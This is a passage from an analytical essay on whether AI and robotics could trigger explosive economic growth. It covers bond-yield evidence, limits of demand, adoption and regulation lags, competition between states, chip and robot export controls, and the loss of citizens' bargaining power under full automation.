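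Direct forecasts vary just as widely. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% growth by 2040, because its author expects automation earlier than Jones does. By contrast, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) concludes from Jones's work that AI will add little to growth over that period.

Bond yields are a rough check on whether investors expect explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so they lend only at high interest rates. In the Ramsey model, the interest rate is ρ + ηg. With Binder's values of 0.10 for ρ and 1.5 for η, lenders who were sure that consumption would double every 26 months would want about 58% a year. In 2025, long-term American government bonds paid only 2% to 3% above inflation. Investors evidently gave an early growth explosion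 a low probability, or hadn't thought about it.

### Who would buy the output

A common objection is that the economy can't grow faster than human wants. If it doubled every year, people would soon have to buy a new car every few days.

People would keep wanting more goods for some time. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, without counting new products. That is at least 3.3 doublings, compared with the six to eight that heat and land might allow. At 20 months per doubling, Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half its output, 3.3 doublings would take five and a half years.

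But people have to be able to pay. If robots did nearly all the work, wages might support very little spending, and most people would depend on shares, pensions or state payments. If the government failed to arrange this income, factories could sit idle while people were poor.

Hammond doubts that investment could replace consumer spending. If owners spent all their income on more machines, he argues, production would outstrip consumption and profits would collapse, as happened with China's empty housing developments. This is convincing for private investors. A company buys a machine because it expects someone to want the final product, and it stops investing when it no longer expects this. But investors would reach this limit only after several doublings, when the most valuable uses had run out.

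States don't invest only for profit. A government that fears its neighbour wants more drones than the neighbour has, so no fixed number is enough. The United States devoted nearly two-fifths of its output to defence at the peak of the Second World War. A ruler might also want monuments or a fleet of spacecraft. Such demand could sustain growth long after households had everything they wanted, though most people would gain little from it.

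### Slow adoption and regulation

New technology usually takes decades to spread. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate that American factories began using electric motors in the late 19th century but did not finish switching until the 1940s. Owners had to rebuild their plants to get the full benefit. AI faces other obstacles, such as checking its work and deciding who is liable for mistakes. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) assumes that AI could technically do 60% of tasks and that, given such obstacles, 80% of those are worth handing over, or about 48% of all tasks.

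Binder thinks slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most. He expects AGI to arrive more like a wave of skilled immigrants than like the motor car, since a capable worker doesn't need a redesigned workplace. The comparison fits office work well and a humanoid in an existing factory reasonably well. New automated factories avoid the problem because they have no old layout to change. Adoption would probably be slowest in industries such as electricity, where a new plant has to connect to a large existing system.

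Regulation can slow growth as well as delay it. A three-year ban on robots postpones growth by three years, but a permit requirement that adds a year to the construction of every factory slows each turn of the loop. In the simple model of construction lags with a = 0.8, raising the average lag from six to 18 months lowers growth from 0.59 to 0.42 per year, so the economy doubles every 20 months instead of every 14. Growth would still be very fast, and to slow it much further, regulators would have to limit the number of robots or power stations, or refuse to let them operate.

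### Whether competition defeats restraint

Binder believes that if a society decided against growth this fast, the decision would not last. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state, and if the United States gave them up, China would soon have a vastly larger industry. Even if both countries agreed to stop, some other country would use the robots for profit.

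He illustrates the pressure with two equal countries, each able to grow at 0.80 per year. If one reinvests only half its output, it will produce a little under half as much as its rival after two years, and about a seventh as much after five.

The example shows that a restrained country falls behind, but not that competition must force it to abandon restraint. The slower country more than doubles its output in those two years and has half of it to consume, while people in the faster country consume nothing and may object. The slower country may also have allies, and three such countries together would produce more than the fast one for the first two years and nine months. If a group of restrained countries began with ten times the fast country's output, they would stay ahead for nearly six years. They could use that time to negotiate, impose an embargo or speed up themselves.

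A complete ban would be much harder to sustain than moderate restraint. A country that didn't grow at all would have a fifth of its rival's output after two years.

Higher output also has to let a country coerce others. If defence is much cheaper than attack, a country can choose slower growth and still be safe. Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* discusses defensive advantage alongside world government and strong global coordination. Nuclear weapons have given small countries some protection, though a much richer rival might eventually build enough interceptors to weaken it.

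### Chips and robots as points of control

An agreement to grow slowly would need some way to detect and stop a country that cheated. Detecting cheating is probably easier than stopping it, because satellites can photograph mines, power stations and factories, and no country could hide electricity use that doubled every year or two.

Advanced chips are the most promising point of control. Only ASML sells EUV machines and TSMC makes most of the best AI processors, so a few governments could decide who gets new chips. Governments already restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. Binder mentions that the United States also briefly put export controls on an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its release.

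Chips that countries already own are a large gap in such a system. At the peak speed Binder gives, a million H100s deliver 3.75 million PFLOP/s. If matching a human brain takes 1 PFLOP/s, a country that owned them could run 3.75 million robots day and night, or 750,000 if the chips sustained only a fifth of that speed. Either number would be enough for a serious start. Chip controls would begin to limit the country only when it had more robots than its chips could run. Older fabs could also supply processors that use more power, and better software would let each chip run more robots. Controls might therefore work for some years, but each year they would have to cover more kinds of chip.

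Robots themselves would be harder to control. Their scarcest parts are gearboxes, which makers can produce without clean rooms, and a car plant can switch to making robots in less than a year. Many countries could learn to build robots. For now, though, Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids, while the United States and its allies control the best chips. Each side could slow the other down, which gives both something to trade. A Forethought podcast episode raises the possibility of a US–China "grand bargain" in connection with industry on Earth and in space. Such an agreement would cover most of the world's capacity for several years, but it would have to include more countries as the technology spread.

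### Power between states

If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival. With fixed technology, that would mean four times as many of the same weapons, which might not be enough against a country with a secure nuclear arsenal. Forethought's podcast with Davidson and MacAskill suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a technological lead of 30 years. An economy growing at 2.3% a year does take 30 years to double, but doubling the number of factories doesn't automatically lead to better weapons. For a large technological lead, the richer country would also have to turn its output into research, and its rival would have to fail to copy the results.

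Davidson and MacAskill also ask whether one country could outgrow the whole world. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output invested half of its output, followed Binder's start-up path and quadrupled its output in 6.6 years. If all other countries kept growing at 3% a year, it would then produce slightly more than the rest of the world combined. Other countries would probably grow faster than that, since they could buy or copy robots, but they would have only a few years to respond.

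They also argue that authoritarian states may have a structural advantage in this race, and that such a state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. A government that doesn't face elections can hold down consumption and override people who object to a power line. In Binder's model, investing 50% of output instead of 30% cuts the time to the first doubling from 5.3 years to 4.3. Investing more than 50% cuts it by only another two or three months. Early on, then, the ability to force people to save would gain a state about a year, and the ability to build quickly might gain it more.

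It is plausible that authoritarian states would build faster, but the case that they would do better overall is much weaker. Much of China's present advantage comes from its suppliers and experienced builders, which a democracy could also develop. Democracies have accepted heavy investment and low consumption in wartime. A state that can order investment can also put huge sums into the wrong things.

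### Political power without labour

Governments have always needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Binder argues that this need has helped keep governments accountable, and that automation would remove the need. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and robots could let every government do the same. He compares human workers to horses, which engines replaced in the fields and in the cavalry.

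Oil states show that the danger is real, but Norway avoided it. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. Countries would have a better chance of doing the same if they settled who would own the robots, and who could vote on their use, before full automation.

Economists expect the tasks that machines have not taken over to hold back growth. Those tasks would also give citizens some bargaining power during an industrial explosion. In one case from Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and workers still earn about two-thirds of national income because the few things they do are essential and expensive. Such workers could strike, and the state would need their taxes. Trammell explains in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality* that with full automation, capital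 becomes a substitute for labour and inheritance matters far more.
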